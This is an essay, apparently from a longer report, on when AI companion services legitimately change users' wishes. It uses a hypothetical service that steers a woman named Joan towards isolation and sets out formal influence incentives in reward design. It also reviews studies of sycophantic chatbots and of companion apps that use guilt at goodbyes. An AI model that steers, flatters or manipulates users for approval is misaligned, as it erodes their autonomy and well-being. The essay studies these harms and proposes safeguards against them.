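This is a good way to compare the methods open to Joan's service. It could grow cooler whenever she mentioned managing her own money, until she stopped wanting to. It could be her only source of ideas about what a good life is like, and keep telling her that contentment is what matters. Or it could persuade her to try a local choir, and let her find out whether she liked it. The last method gives her something to attend to and leaves her free to dislike it, whereas a tablet that directly created a liking for quiet evenings would give her nothing to attend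 to. But people's attention is only as free as their choice of what to attend to, and a companion who talks to them every day can limit that choice by repeatedly pointing out the same pleasant things.

The researcher Nora Ammann proposes judging a change of values by its process. The more a person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it, the more legitimate it is. Her examples all end in a love of jazz. Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley doesn't search for jazz videos, but an automated recommender keeps supplying them, and Finley watches them and becomes obsessed. Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's is not, and Finley's falls somewhere between. Since the result is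 the same in all three cases, the differences in legitimacy can't depend on whether jazz is worth loving.

Ammann accepts that the criterion is incomplete and will rule out some changes that people would have been glad of, such as making everyone peaceful at the press of a button. The criterion also seems too strict about changes that nobody can stop halfway. A patient under anaesthetic can't redirect the surgeon, but she may have chosen the operation freely and understood that she couldn't change her mind once it began.

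Holt did not direct the change and can't undo parenthood, so by Ammann's criterion Holt's partner and society brought the change about illegitimately. Yet for Pettigrew, Holt's later wish for a second child can support consent. Both can be right, because Ammann's criterion concerns whether others were entitled to bring about the change, while Pettigrew's explanation concerns what the person can consent to afterwards. Similarly, the service may not have been entitled to make Joan prefer quiet evenings, but if she came to value them by living through them with other options open, she can now validly choose them.

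### Signs to look for

Since no single definition sorts every case, a judge should consider several signs together. A medical purpose is relevant, mainly because it sets a limit. Openness is nearly always necessary, but the example of the alcoholic's rival showed that it isn't enough. Room for reflection deserves more weight, because a person with time and other people to talk to can discover what the modifier left out. The judge should also ask who gains. Profit doesn't prove manipulation, since doctors are paid too, but it matters if the modifier earns more when the person changes in a particular direction.

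How easily a treatment can be reversed depends partly on what happens if nobody acts. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, point out that most drugs wear off, so a patient who continues has to take another dose, often when she feels the effects least. Stimulation continues until someone stops it, and the patient decides whether to stop it while under its influence. Joan's adjustments resemble stimulation, even if the service uses tablets, because the service keeps making them unless she objects.

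The table compares her service with a clear case of treatment, in which an independent doctor prescribes an antidepressant for a man with depression, and a clear case of manipulation, the cult that Elsa joined.

| Sign | Doctor's antidepressant | Joan's service | Elsa's cult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To relieve a diagnosed disorder, with recovery as the goal | To raise contentment, with no diagnosis or end point | To make every member share the cult's taste |
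| Openness | He knows the drug, its aim and its likely side effects | She knows the aim, but not the method, the level or the effect on her wishes | The cult works on her by techniques meant to overcome her judgment |
| Room for reflection | He can take time and ask his family or another doctor | She talks mostly to the service | Drugs and group pressure leave her very little |
| Who gains | Mainly the patient; the doctor earns the same if he declines | Joan, and the service if she grows more attached to it | Mainly the cult |
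| Ease of reversal | He can come off it gradually, though he may have withdrawal symptoms | She can object, but the adjustments continue until she does | She would have to leave the group and unlearn what it taught her |

Joan's service is neither wholly treatment nor wholly manipulation, and a judge can assess its actions separately. Lifting a low mood that she had wanted to escape for decades looks like treatment, or at least help. Continuing without a limit, while remaining almost the only voice she hears, has several marks of manipulation. The judge could accept her improved mood as a benefit without counting her new indifference to company as a reason to let the service continue.

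## Checking whether an AI system is shaping the wishes it serves

Joan's service could have led her to prefer quiet evenings without its builders deciding that it should. If they trained its AI system on users' ratings, behaviour that earned higher ratings would have become more common. A rating depends on both what the system does and what the user likes, and months of daily conversation can affect what the user likes. Training can therefore favour conversation that makes users easier to please, even if nobody at the company intends or notices this.

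An optimising system has an influence incentive when it can score better by changing its user's wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may score better by soothing her worries about her health than by reminding her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied with her fast food, though she might have been horrified by that outcome when she made the request.

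### A scorekeeper who changes

Engineers usually describe this sort of task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward set by a fixed reward function. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, has the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a family of functions, one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. In simplified notation, *R*(*a*, θ) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action *a*. An action can now change θ, so it can raise later rewards by changing the person who gives them. To calculate the total, someone has to decide which θ to use for the reward at each step.

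Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a baseline in which the system does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for that objective makes the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would under the baseline.

A two-day example with invented scores shows how much it matters who judges the conversations. Each day the service can have an ordinary conversation with Joan or one that steers her towards staying in. Joan now scores an ordinary conversation 3 and a steered one 1. A steered conversation changes her so that by the next day she scores ordinary conversations 0 and steered ones 8. An ordinary conversation returns her to her present outlook.

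| Conversations on the two days | Joan as she is each day | Joan as she started | Joan as she ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ordinary | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Ordinary, steered | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| Steered, ordinary | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Steered, steered | 1 + 8 = 9 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

If Joan scores each day by the wishes she has that day, steering her twice beats leaving her alone by 9 points to 6. Steering scores 2 points lower on the first day and 5 points higher on the second. If she scores both days by the wishes she has at the end, steering wins by 16 to 6, and if she scores both by the wishes she had at the start, it loses by 2 to 6.

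Steering is more likely to produce the higher total score over a longer period. Let *a* be the altered Joan's score for a steered conversation. Over *n* days, ordinary conversations score 3*n* in total and steered ones score 1 + (*n* − 1)*a*, so steering her every day beats never steering her when *a* is greater than 3 + 2/(*n* − 1). That threshold is 5 over two days, 4 over three, and barely above 3 over a year. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for irreversible changes. If the long-run average reward is clearly higher after the change, a long enough planning period always creates an influence incentive.

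Planning only for the short term does not fully solve the problem. A system that plans one step ahead will choose clickbait because it earns clicks now, even though it later loses the website its readers' trust. Planning further ahead may avoid this, which was one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods for its recommendations.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. The third column applies each of them to the scores above.

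| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Best for Joan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Steering | Favours turning her into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging every step | Steering | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Ordinary talk | Can lock in old wishes or make her later self miserable |
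| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the system | Ordinary talk | Gives up on helping her improve beyond that, and can still favour bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with no change to how she would have developed | Ordinary talk | May allow little more than doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Ordinary talk | Makes the system less capable, and still allows clickbait |
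| Privileged reward | Whichever version of her somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her, none of whom may do worse than if the system did nothing | Ordinary talk | Often allows only doing nothing |

Some existing systems have objectives like those in the first two rows. Recommender systems that count clicks as they happen come close to real-time reward. Developers have commonly trained chatbots by asking people to compare finished answers, which is more like final reward. People can prefer an answer because it is flattering or because its faults are hidden.

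The safety of initial reward depends on when the developers first record a person's wishes. If they first record Joan's wishes after the service has altered her, this objective will favour steering and keep her altered. It can also harm a person by serving her original wishes. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximised his initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there.

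The cautious objectives have a different drawback, which is that they can also block good influence. Suppose the steered conversation encourages Joan to try a choir. She finds the suggestion tiresome on the first day and loves singing on the second, and all the scores are the same as before. The five objectives that stopped the system from steering her into staying at home now stop it from encouraging her to join the choir. Carroll and colleagues make this point about a man named Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The influence can seem desirable if the same numbers describe a different story. A developer therefore can't choose the right objective from the scores alone, and has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

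These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show that deployed systems often fail in these ways. They also assume that someone knows exactly how the person's wishes respond to each action. And it is hard to say what "doing nothing" would mean for Joan, since stopping the service would leave her without her main company.

### Wishes about one's own wishes

The formal model gives Joan no direct way to say how she would like her wishes to change. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) think such wishes are needed to separate permissible preference change from manipulation. They describe meta-preferences, which are about what one's preferences should be, and "preference-change preferences", which are about how one's preferences form. For example, someone may want to lose a prejudice but object to losing it through subliminal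 messages.

Franklin and colleagues call for research and don't offer a finished test, but their distinction suggests asking Joan beforehand whether she would like to become someone who enjoys being alone. She could also be asked whether she would accept encouragement to try new things, or praise that depends on her choices. A judge could learn from her answers which changes and methods she accepts, while Ammann's criterion concerns how far she directs the change as it happens. Her answers would not settle everything, because Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Someone would also have to ask her before the service could alter these answers.

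### What 1.5 million conversations contained

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which came partly from Anthropic, was the first large study of whether AI assistants might distort people's judgment in ordinary use. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The study defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less true to her own values, or her actions less in line with those values.

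A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so they rated the potential for each kind of distortion. For value judgments, the scale was as follows:

- **None:** the assistant helps the user clarify her own values.
- **Mild:** the user sometimes asks for its opinion but keeps the final say.
- **Moderate:** the user regularly relies on it to rule on right and wrong, for instance by asking whether she is a good person.
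- **Severe:** the user systematically hands over moral judgment, for instance by saying she trusts only its ethical guidance.

One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest, so the researchers did not have to read private chats. On a test set that people also labelled, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts ratings of "moderate" and "severe" for the same conversation as agreement, so the exact rates of severe cases are less certain than the sample size suggests.

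Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the rates for value judgments and actions were lower but above 0.01%. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. It was also more common when users were vulnerable, attached to the assistant or dependent on it. Joan's conversations would fall into several of these riskier groups.

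In the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves. They asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, the assistant answered confidently, and they seldom pushed back. This shows that people delegated a judgment, but not that the assistant changed their values, since a woman who asks whether her boyfriend is selfish may already have decided that he is.

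The researchers looked separately for signs that harm had occurred. They found signs that people had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their own values in 0.018%. In about 50 of the latter, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and often regretted it at once. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgments in this sample, but they could detect one only if the user recognised the distortion and said so in the same conversation, so they would have missed anyone whose values had shifted unnoticed.

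### Approval and the rise over time

To study trends, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample, of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. New Claude models came out around June, but the increase was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to confide in the assistant, and different people may have been leaving feedback.

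Users gave a higher-than-average share of thumbs-up to conversations with potential for any of the three distortions, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments, which often included regret, scored well below average. Users' ratings therefore reflected only the harms they noticed. The comparison is limited because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

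Training directly on this feedback could create an influence incentive. Many developers instead train a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgment. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. This did not substantially change the share of answers that took over the user's judgment. The result is mildly reassuring because the model did not strongly reward such answers, but it did not reliably discourage them either. The test also covered only single answers, so it could not detect any advantage from changing a user over months.

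All of these findings come from one company's users, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow a person like Joan from one month to the next. To do that, researchers have to recruit people, assign them to different chatbots at random and keep asking them questions.

### Experiments on attachment

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment on attachment. The researchers adjusted a chatbot's internal workings to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer ones joked, simulated emotions and acted as if they cared about the relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or politics. Another 1,506 people had only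 one conversation.

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting more of it, and the warmer versions of the chatbot affected the two differently. In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Yet over the month, the warmer versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and the most extreme version put people off. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, or for every 11 who also discussed personal matters.

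The warmer versions made no measurable difference to mental health. Their estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but no worse than people who had a single conversation. The personal conversations may therefore have failed to help rather than done harm.

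A smaller trial also found little effect on average. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or effects on their relationships, though the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. The trial had 183 participants, so it could have missed a small effect. A follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

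That result counts against treating every companion chatbot as addictive, but products differ. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with tactics, such as appeals to guilt, that significantly increased how long people stayed. If Joan's service did this, a rise in her daily use would be poor evidence that she valued the conversations more.

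Surveys have found worse results than the trials. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, links sustained companionship with chatbots to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. But unhappy people may seek out chatbots, and surveys cannot fully separate that from harm the chatbots cause. The trials avoid this problem, but they tested short daily sessions. Joan talks to her service every day and often to nobody else, so the trials' average results may not apply to her.

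### Experiments on flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

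In a 2025 preprint with the same title, participants also preferred the flattering version, rating its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. However, the researchers had instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so some of the difference may have come from that chatbot's criticism.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison, a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In the main study, 1,364 Americans spent three weeks discussing personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. On a 7-point scale, the flattered group came 0.37 points closer than the neutral group to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. They were also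 less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70). Both effects were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations.

The main change in the flattered group was that they now felt the chatbot understood them nearly as well as the people in their lives did. They did not spend less time with other people, feel less understood by them, or become measurably less humble about their own opinions. If Joan's view of a chatbot changed in the same way, a neighbour's company might come to seem like hard work although the neighbour had not changed. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Letting users pick the style they like would therefore not protect them from this effect.

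### Good reasons to lean on a system

Relying on an AI system can also be sensible. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, cites work by Garofalo and Vecchione and by Martin and colleagues in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Kirk and colleagues found that the warmer versions lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points more than the colder ones, although the benefit faded over the month. For someone in distress at two in the morning, an hour of relief is worth having even if it has no lasting effect.

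People may also reasonably want to hand over decisions. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not harmful in itself and that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Patients defer to doctors, and people in acute crisis may need safety and support more than help clarifying their values. Joan may be tired of deciding everything alone. If she asks the service to choose her electricity supplier, or even to tell her firmly to go to bed, she is using it for her own purposes.

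*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) similarly accepts the loss of some skills. People who rely on calculators get worse at mental arithmetic, but they can pursue larger goals more easily. Losing the ability to make one's own decisions or control one's own values is more serious. Joan can safely forget how to compare electricity tariffs, but if she can no longer tell, without asking the service, whether she wants company, she has lost an ability she needs to judge the service.

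### What to measure instead of satisfaction

To check whether the service is serving Joan's wishes or shaping them, an evaluator should ask for her views after a break from it. Someone else would need to keep her company during the break, as in any fair test of how she is without the service. Asking on the last day of use would be misleading, because in Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at parting rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. If, after the break, she misses the conversations but not her new indifference to her neighbours, the service can act on that difference.

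Evaluators also need to compare Joan's answers with what she valued earlier. Before the first adjustment, someone independent could record what matters to her, what she would like to become, and which kinds of influence she would accept. If her later choices conflict with the record, that is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the system changed her, since she may have changed her mind without any help from AI. To allow for this, an evaluator can randomly assign some users to a version that does not adapt to their approval, then check whether the usual version moves people further from their earlier values or in a direction that suits the company. The comparison group provides a baseline that is hard to define for Joan alone.

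The evaluator should also test how well Joan manages without the service. Buijsman and colleagues describe a study in which AI prompts helped students give better feedback on each other's work. When the researchers removed the prompts, the students' comments became shorter and more generic. Their performance with the prompts had been little guide to what they could do alone. For a few weeks, Joan could pay her own bills, arrange a prescription and decide how to spend her evenings. Making her more cheerful would raise a satisfaction score, but it would not by itself improve her results on this test. If she struggles, the evaluator should find out whether she could do these things before the service took them over.

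Average results can hide harm to the people most at risk, so an evaluator should also look at individual results. A service could leave most users unaffected but make a few unable to cope without it, and those few would probably include people with nobody else to talk to.

Developers might train their systems on these measures, but any measure that a system can affect by changing its users may give it a new incentive to influence them. Sharma and colleagues recommend preference models that explicitly reward users' empowerment, which would probably be better than rewarding approval alone but could carry the same risk. A system rewarded for agreement with a user's earlier values could discourage her from reconsidering them, and one rewarded for her approval after a break could change her deeply enough that the effect outlasts the break. Evaluators should therefore keep some of their questions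 and tests out of training, and someone other than the company should choose which.

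## Setting up a consent process and keeping a way out

If an evaluator discovers that the service has been shaping Joan's wishes, that helps her only if she can still leave. By then she may feel ill without her tablets, have nobody else to talk to, and see no reason to go. Whoever arranges her consent should therefore also arrange her way out before the first adjustment, while she can still judge the terms by wishes the service hasn't changed.

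### Before the first adjustment

Joan first needs an adviser who doesn't work for the service. The adviser should see her alone, as the solicitor does in the mortgage cases, and write down what she cares about and what she would hate to lose. This step fails if the service picks the adviser or pays the adviser more when clients say yes. John Doe's case had a similar problem, because the investigator set up both committees. The step can also fail if the adviser knows only what the service chose to disclose, so the adviser should be able to see the results for earlier clients, including those who left.

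Joan and the adviser then write down the aim and the stopping rules. The aim needs an end point, such as "keep my mood at about 6 out of 10 for six months". The stopping rules should mostly concern things other people can observe, because a more contented Joan may not mind them. The adjustments might pause if she has seen nobody in person for three weeks, or if she hands over more control of her money. Sometimes a rule will be triggered for an unrelated reason, such as flu keeping her at home, so there should be a pause and a conversation before anyone ends the change for good. Letting the service take the measurements would be a more serious mistake, because it would then decide whether to stop something it profits from.

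Joan also needs another source of everything the service provides. It has to exist before she agrees, even if she never uses it, or she isn't free to refuse. Another doctor can hold a copy of her records and agree in advance to take over her prescriptions, and a relative or a bank can have authority to pay her bills. Company can't be kept in reserve, so she needs to start seeing other people straight away, perhaps with a weekly visitor. These arrangements may turn out to exist only on paper. For example, the doctor could have a four-month waiting list when she rings. An easy test is to ask that doctor to renew her prescription once before any adjustment begins.

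### Once the change has begun

The change should begin with a trial, so that Joan has some evidence of how it affects her. The trial should start with small adjustments, which should stop on a fixed date unless she asks for more. A short trial may mislead her, but a long one gives her time to become dependent. A trial can also continue because she is comfortable and nobody is responsible for ending it.

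The next step is an off-state review, in which the adviser asks her again once the effects have worn off. If she refuses in either state, the change stops. The main mistake is asking too soon, during withdrawal.

If she consents in both states, the adjustments can continue until a fixed date, when she has to consent again. Shaw and colleagues report similar recommendations for brain stimulation, with continuing reassessment that includes relatives or carers. Renewal is useless if she only presses a button every three months. The adviser can prevent this by asking which changes she would undo and by reading her earlier notes back to her.

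### Changes that nobody can undo

Destroying brain tissue rules out three of these steps. A surgeon can't offer a trial, nobody can question the patient with the treatment switched off, and renewing consent would serve no purpose because the operation is already done. Stopping rules can apply only up to the operation. The patient can still have an independent adviser, a written aim and another supplier, but that supplier can offer only aftercare and can't reverse the operation.

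Going slowly beforehand makes up for some of this. The patient can consent several times, weeks apart, and doctors can first try a reversible treatment with a similar aim, such as stimulating the same area. That treatment will predict the permanent result only roughly. Because these substitutes are weak, a modifier on whom the patient depends should not permanently change her contentment unless she is suffering severely and reversible treatments have failed. Joan, who has managed her life for decades, is far from meeting these conditions.

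### Stopping an antidepressant

Even a reversible treatment can be hard to stop. The body adapts to an antidepressant, and someone who stops taking it may feel dizzy or sick for a while. If she starts again, the symptoms usually go away, which can look like proof that she needed the drug all along.

Henssler, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms*, pooled 79 studies to estimate how often people have symptoms after stopping antidepressants. According to the University of Cologne, 16,532 of the patients had taken an antidepressant and 4,470 a placebo. About one in three had symptoms after stopping an antidepressant, compared with one in six after stopping a placebo, according to Healio's *15% of patients experience antidepressant discontinuation symptoms, which are mostly mild* (2024). The difference suggests that the drug causes symptoms in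 about 15% of people who stop taking it. About one in 35 people who stopped an antidepressant had severe symptoms.

A 2025 review by Michail Kalfas and colleagues was similarly reassuring. It covered 50 studies and 17,828 people, according to HealthDay's *Few discontinuation symptoms reported after stopping antidepressants* (2025). A week after stopping, people had on average one more symptom than those who stayed on the drug or stopped a placebo. The most common symptom was dizziness, with odds 5.5 times higher than after stopping a placebo (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 8.0), according to epocrates. The review found no link between stopping and worse mood.

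Moncrieff and colleagues dispute these figures in *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*, where they reanalysed Henssler's data and calculated a different incidence. Baethge, Bschor and Henssler (2025), in *Double counting, double standards*, replied that the reanalysis had dropped 97% of the patients and all the placebo results. *False reassurances based on inadequate data not helpful*, the critics' answer, points out that the usual scale counts symptoms without grading them, so a mild headache after a placebo can cancel out a disabling one after the drug. Even in Henssler's data, severe symptoms were five times as likely after an antidepressant as after a placebo. Comparing the drug with a placebo is still the right way to estimate how many people it affects, but the critics are right that the comparison doesn't show how badly those people are affected. The averages are also less certain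 for long-term users. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre wanted more data on this group, and about half of British users have taken antidepressants for more than a year.

Expectation may account for part of the difficulty. *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication*, a review of several classes of drug, puts the rate of withdrawal symptoms for one common type of antidepressant at 55% in surveys and open studies, but 30% in blinded trials, in which people don't know whether they have stopped. People with bad experiences may be more likely to answer surveys, but those who know they have stopped may also expect to feel ill. A modifier could therefore make leaving harder just by describing withdrawal vividly, so the adviser should explain it instead.

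In *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?*, 50% of the patients who stopped reported four or more symptoms, compared with 21% of a control group, and assessments made sooner after stopping found more symptoms. An adviser who holds the off-state review some weeks after the last dose is therefore more likely to hear what the person thinks of the treatment, rather than how they feel in withdrawal.

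Waiting is risky, however, because the depression may come back. Among people who have responded to an antidepressant, continuing it lowers the risk of relapse from roughly 40% to 20%. The most recent pooled estimate in the review implies about one extra relapse for every six people who stop. In many of the trials, people were taken off the drug quickly, so a gradual and supervised break may be safer. But if someone's last depression endangered her life, the adviser should probably skip the full break and rely on what she said before treatment, perhaps along with her answers on a lower dose.

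### Losing an implant

People can also depend on a device that doesn't act on their mood. In 2010 Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant that monitored her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely, so she could take medication in time. She came to feel that it was part of her. Then the company, NeuroVista, ran out of money and the participants had to give up their implants. Leggett and her husband tried to buy hers and were ready to remortgage their house, but surgeons removed it against her wishes. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues, who interviewed her, argued in 2023 that such removals may raise questions of human rights.

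Other patients have kept an implant after losing the company that maintained it. Autonomic Technologies made a stimulator for cluster headaches that sits behind the cheekbone, not in the brain. The company collapsed in 2019, leaving about 700 people with a device it no longer supported.

These patients had consented to an operation and its medical risks, but they were harmed by a commercial risk. A modifier should therefore tell people how long it can afford to continue. It should also set aside money before the first operation, so that each patient can later choose between maintenance and removal. Someone else has to hold that money, since a bankrupt company can't keep a promise to pay.

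### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Part of Joan's imaginary service now exists. Since January 2026, Utah has allowed an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including antidepressants such as sertraline and fluoxetine. The patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and how well the drug is working. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a drug or change a dose, though each renewal of an antidepressant is still a decision to keep altering someone's mood.

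The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The patient has to consent, and she can ask for a human physician at any point. Doctronic has to tell her that she is dealing with an AI and explain how the company will use her data, which it may not sell or use for advertising. A physician checks each prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000. Physicians then check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

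On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had heard of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgment. The American College of Physicians likewise said that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. State officials refused the next day. Their reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), mainly argued that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer for the first phase, but not for the later ones, when prescriptions go out before anyone checks them. The pilot has moved cautiously so far. In October, physicians still had to approve each renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia,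 de hol az orvos?* (2026).

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, or six or seven of every hundred requests, the reviewer wanted more information first, though a second physician usually thought this unnecessary. When the AI declined to renew, physicians found it too cautious 31% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the company's own physicians reviewed it. The state has since begun an independent review.

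A more serious weakness is that the system may lack a record of a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for anyone taking a common type of antidepressant. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a pharmacy record can miss such a diagnosis. The office still encouraged access to full medical records but did not require it, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a requirement could exclude many of them. It proposed extra checks for several riskier drugs, but not for antidepressants. It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, later listed updated terms among the improvements. Michelle Mello, a health law professor,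 said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have yet to decide who is responsible when such a system makes a mistake.

A second company, Legion Health, has permission to renew only psychiatric drugs. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that the company planned to begin by the end of the year. Patients will have to opt in, and the AI can't start drugs or change doses. A clinician will check each of the first 250 requests before the renewal goes through, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires the clinician and the AI to agree more than 98% of the time before Legion can move on. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short. But according to the state's slides, Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, so two doctors might not reach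 98% either.

Legion's system must also pass a case to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or worsening symptoms. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reports that urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If that means three eight-hour working days, it is far too slow for a suicidal patient.

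| Step | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Independent adviser | Not met; the physician a patient can ask for works with the company | Not met; a patient can ask for a clinician, but the state lists no outside adviser |
| Written aims and stopping rules | Partly met; same drug and dose, and doubtful cases go to a physician | Mostly met; adds specific psychiatric warning signs |
| Limited trial | The state is testing the AI, not how the drug suits each patient | The same |
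| Off-state review | Not met | Not met |
| Renewed consent | Mostly met; nothing continues unless the patient asks again | Mostly met; she opts in and requests renewals |
| Another supplier | Partly met; she may still have her old doctor, but the agreement has no plan for patients if it ends | Partly met; she may still have her old doctor |

The lack of an off-state review matters less here than in Joan's case, because a doctor chose the drug and the dose. Doctronic's patients must also see a clinician after a limited number of refills, and that visit would be a natural time to ask whether they still want the drug. Both companies handle renewed consent better than Joan's service, which keeps adjusting her until she objects.

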